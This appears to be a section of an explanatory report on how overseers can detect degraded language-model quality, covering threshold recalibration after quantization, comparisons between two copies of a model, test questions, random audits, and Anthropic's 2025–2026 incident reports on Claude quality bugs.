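Overseers can choose the threshold again after each change. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) did this for quantized models, using answer probability, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They gave three models science questions from ARC-Challenge and used half the questions to choose a threshold that should keep the error rate of accepted answers at or below 10%. They repeated this with 500 random splits. For the 4-bit versions, they chose the threshold using the 4-bit model's own answers.

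| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit → 4-bit | Answers accepted | Error rate of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% → 84.6% | 84.9% → 75.6% | 7.0% → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% → 79.3% | 69.5% → 61.8% | 6.7% → 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% → 74.1% | 29.4% → 5.8% | 5.4% → 2.5% |

Recalibration kept the average error rate below 10% by sending more questions to reviewers when the model's quality fell. The increase was out of proportion to the damage in Gemma, which lost less than four points of accuracy but could answer only a fifth as many questions on its own. The error rate still exceeded 10% in 8% to 15% of the splits for the 4-bit models, although the method aims for at most 5% of splits. Salem and colleagues attribute similar excesses in the 16-bit models to small samples. Another likely reason is that they tried 100 thresholds without the correction that Shen uses.

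The study didn't apply the 16-bit threshold to the 4-bit models, so it doesn't show how much harm an outdated threshold would do after quantization. But when the prompt was changed to ask Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the error rate of answers accepted under the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of answers accepted fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

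A threshold can also fail when the mix of questions changes. The researchers set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set where half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty prevented this in Qwen and Llama. Their full method, which combines thresholds for groups with one for all questions, met the limit in every trial for those two models, but accepted fewer than half of the answers. A single threshold strict enough to accept that few answers worked about as well for each group, so most of the benefit came from accepting fewer answers.

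Recalibration needs correct labels from the setting where the model is used. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B to a new set of questions, 25 labels were too few to accept any answers. This follows from Shen's formula, which puts the highest plausible error rate for a sample with no errors at $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. That rate doesn't fall below 10% until *n* reaches 29. With 100 labels, the model could answer 56% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%. Flipping 10% of the labels at random made the rule stricter, cutting the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 9%.

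Overseers who set a confidence threshold without a safety margin should expect to exceed their target error rate about half the time. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports this for commercial systems that return a confidence value with each decision. Thresholds chosen to give at most 5% errors on one sample gave more than 5% on new questions in 49% to 53% of the tests across languages. Adding a margin reduced the share of requests that systems could handle on their own, especially outside English. With 500 labels, one system could be certified for English in every attempt but for Khmer in only 12%. With the margin, another system, gpt-6-luna, could handle 24% of English requests on its own and an average of 6% in other languages, compared with 59% of English requests under a fixed threshold of 0.9.

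In the 1,000-answer example, recalibration would work as intended even in the worst case, where 30% of the answers are wrong at every confidence level. No threshold would meet a 10% error limit, so the rule would send every answer to reviewers.

### Comparing two copies of the model

Labels are expensive, so it would help if two versions of a model could check each other. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, had an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B answer 4,199 multiple-choice questions while a 6-bit copy read the same prompts. Their best disagreement score was one minus the probability that the 6-bit copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer. They compared it with the *entropy* of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities,

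$$H = -\sum_o p_o \log p_o$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over several options *o*. The score found wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, and entropy, which requires no second copy, with one of 0.682. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 0.766 and 0.767.

The second copy added so little because it was unsure about mostly the same questions. Coarser copies were worse. The score from a 3-bit copy had an AUROC of 0.472 over all 8,398 questions, slightly worse than guessing. Running the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better, with AUROCs of 0.732 and 0.809, which fits the benefit of averaging over option orders.

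The 8-bit copy was nearly as accurate as the original, so this experiment was about catching a working model's ordinary mistakes. An overseer worried about damage would learn more by comparing the version in use with an intact reference copy. Khan and T don't propose this as a monitor, but their results for Qwen3-0.6B include the figures needed, with the 8-bit copy, which got 49.5% right, as the reference.

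| Weights | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy's |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 5-bit | 47.3% | 32.4% |
| 4-bit | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| 3-bit | 24.6% | 74.3% |

The share of changed answers rose with the damage, and an overseer can measure it without labels. Accuracy on a set of questions can't fall by more points than the percentage of answers that changed, so if the two copies agree on 97% of the answers, quantization has lowered accuracy by at most three points. A large share of changed answers doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, since the 6-bit copy changed almost a sixth of its answers and was no less accurate.

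This comparison requires someone to keep an intact copy of the model and run it on a sample of real questions. It works best when answers are short enough to match automatically. It can't detect poor inputs, which affect both copies, or faulty fine-tuning that predates the intact copy.

### Test questions and random audits

Two simpler checks measure accuracy directly and don't rely on confidence at all. In the first, the overseer regularly gives the model a fixed set of questions with known answers. The number needed depends on how small a fall matters. To notice a fall from accuracy $a_0$ to $a_1$ 80% of the time, with a false alarm in 5% of tests, the set needs about

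$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}}{a_0 - a_1}\right)^2$$

questions. The fall from 90% to 70% in the example needs only about 20. A fall from 90% to 87% needs about 670.

Test questions can't reveal damage to abilities they don't cover. Wang and Bagci found that compressed models lose facts with rare answers first, so a set of questions with common answers could miss the early damage. Multiple-choice questions can miss damage that appears only when a model writes its own answers, as it did in *Knowingly Wrong*.

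In a random audit, the overseer has someone check a random sample of the real answers that the threshold rule accepted, regardless of their confidence. In the example, an audit of 50 accepted answers would contain about one error for the intact model, six for the damaged model if its confidence still ranks answers perfectly, and 15 if its confidence no longer ranks them. If five or more errors trigger an investigation, the intact model would trigger one in about 1% of audits, the damaged model with perfect ranking in about 77%, and the damaged model without ranking in almost all of them.

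These 50 extra checks raise the reviewers' workload by a quarter, but they also show the error rate among answers that would otherwise go unread, which the threshold rule does not reveal. An audit still depends on reviewers who can recognise errors, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should look up the right answer instead of judging the model's reasoning. Users may also have acted on the answers before the audit takes place.

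### How two real faults came to light

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted output on one kind of chip. The third, a compiler error, affected how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected its next token.

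Users noticed the faults in Claude before Anthropic did. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults, one of which had lasted from August 5 to September 4. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its own evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

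Such faults are hard to catch with test questions because they can affect only a small share of requests. If a fault cuts accuracy from 90% to 70% but affects only 16% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 3.2 points. An overseer would need about 590 test questions to notice that drop reliably, and the questions would have to reach the faulty servers in the same proportion as real requests.

A second case followed in spring 2026, when users complained that the programming tool Claude Code had got worse. Fortune (2026) reports that several cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product:

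- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced an update meant to delete old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity. Because of a bug, the tool went on deleting it at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fix came on April 10.
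- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which harmed the quality of the code. It removed the instruction four days later.

The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. At first, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the users' complaints. Weeks of testing had also shown no harm from the instruction about length. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to the tool's standing instructions, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

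Neither account covers the models' stated confidence, so we can't tell from these cases whether it fell. But in both, a developer with extensive evaluations learned of degraded reasoning mainly from complaints. An overseer should therefore give users an easy way to report bad answers, and treat a cluster of reports as a reason to test the model even if the number of alerts hasn't changed.

### Keeping stated confidence as one signal among several

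Test questions and user reports can show that a model has got worse, but they don't identify which of its current answers are wrong. Stated confidence gives a number for each answer, takes almost no extra compute, and is available wherever a model can write text. Probes might do better, but they need access to the model's activations. Stated confidence can be worth using even if it ranks answers weakly. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63 but still helped cut the error rate of accepted answers by a third.

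Larger models may give overseers more useful statements of confidence. In preregistered tests of commercial models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that models that reason before answering gave more finely graded confidence, although average confidence still exceeded accuracy.

Signals also work better together when they carry different information. In Khan and T's tests of Qwen3-0.6B, combining the model's answer probabilities with its answers under a different option order gave an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.682 for the probabilities alone. A low value on either signal is a good reason to check an answer, but high stated confidence does little to justify exempting one from random audits, because the threshold rule can't catch confident errors.

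Stated confidence is safest when overseers use it to choose which answers reviewers read first and use measured accuracy to choose how many they read. In the 1,000-answer example, the audit would detect the problem, and the reviewers' findings would then show what to do. If nearly all the 200 reviewed answers are wrong, confidence still ranks the answers well, and raising the threshold until reviewers check 283 answers brings the error rate of the rest back below 2.5%. If only 60 are wrong, no threshold will help, and the overseer has to review everything or stop using the model until someone repairs it.
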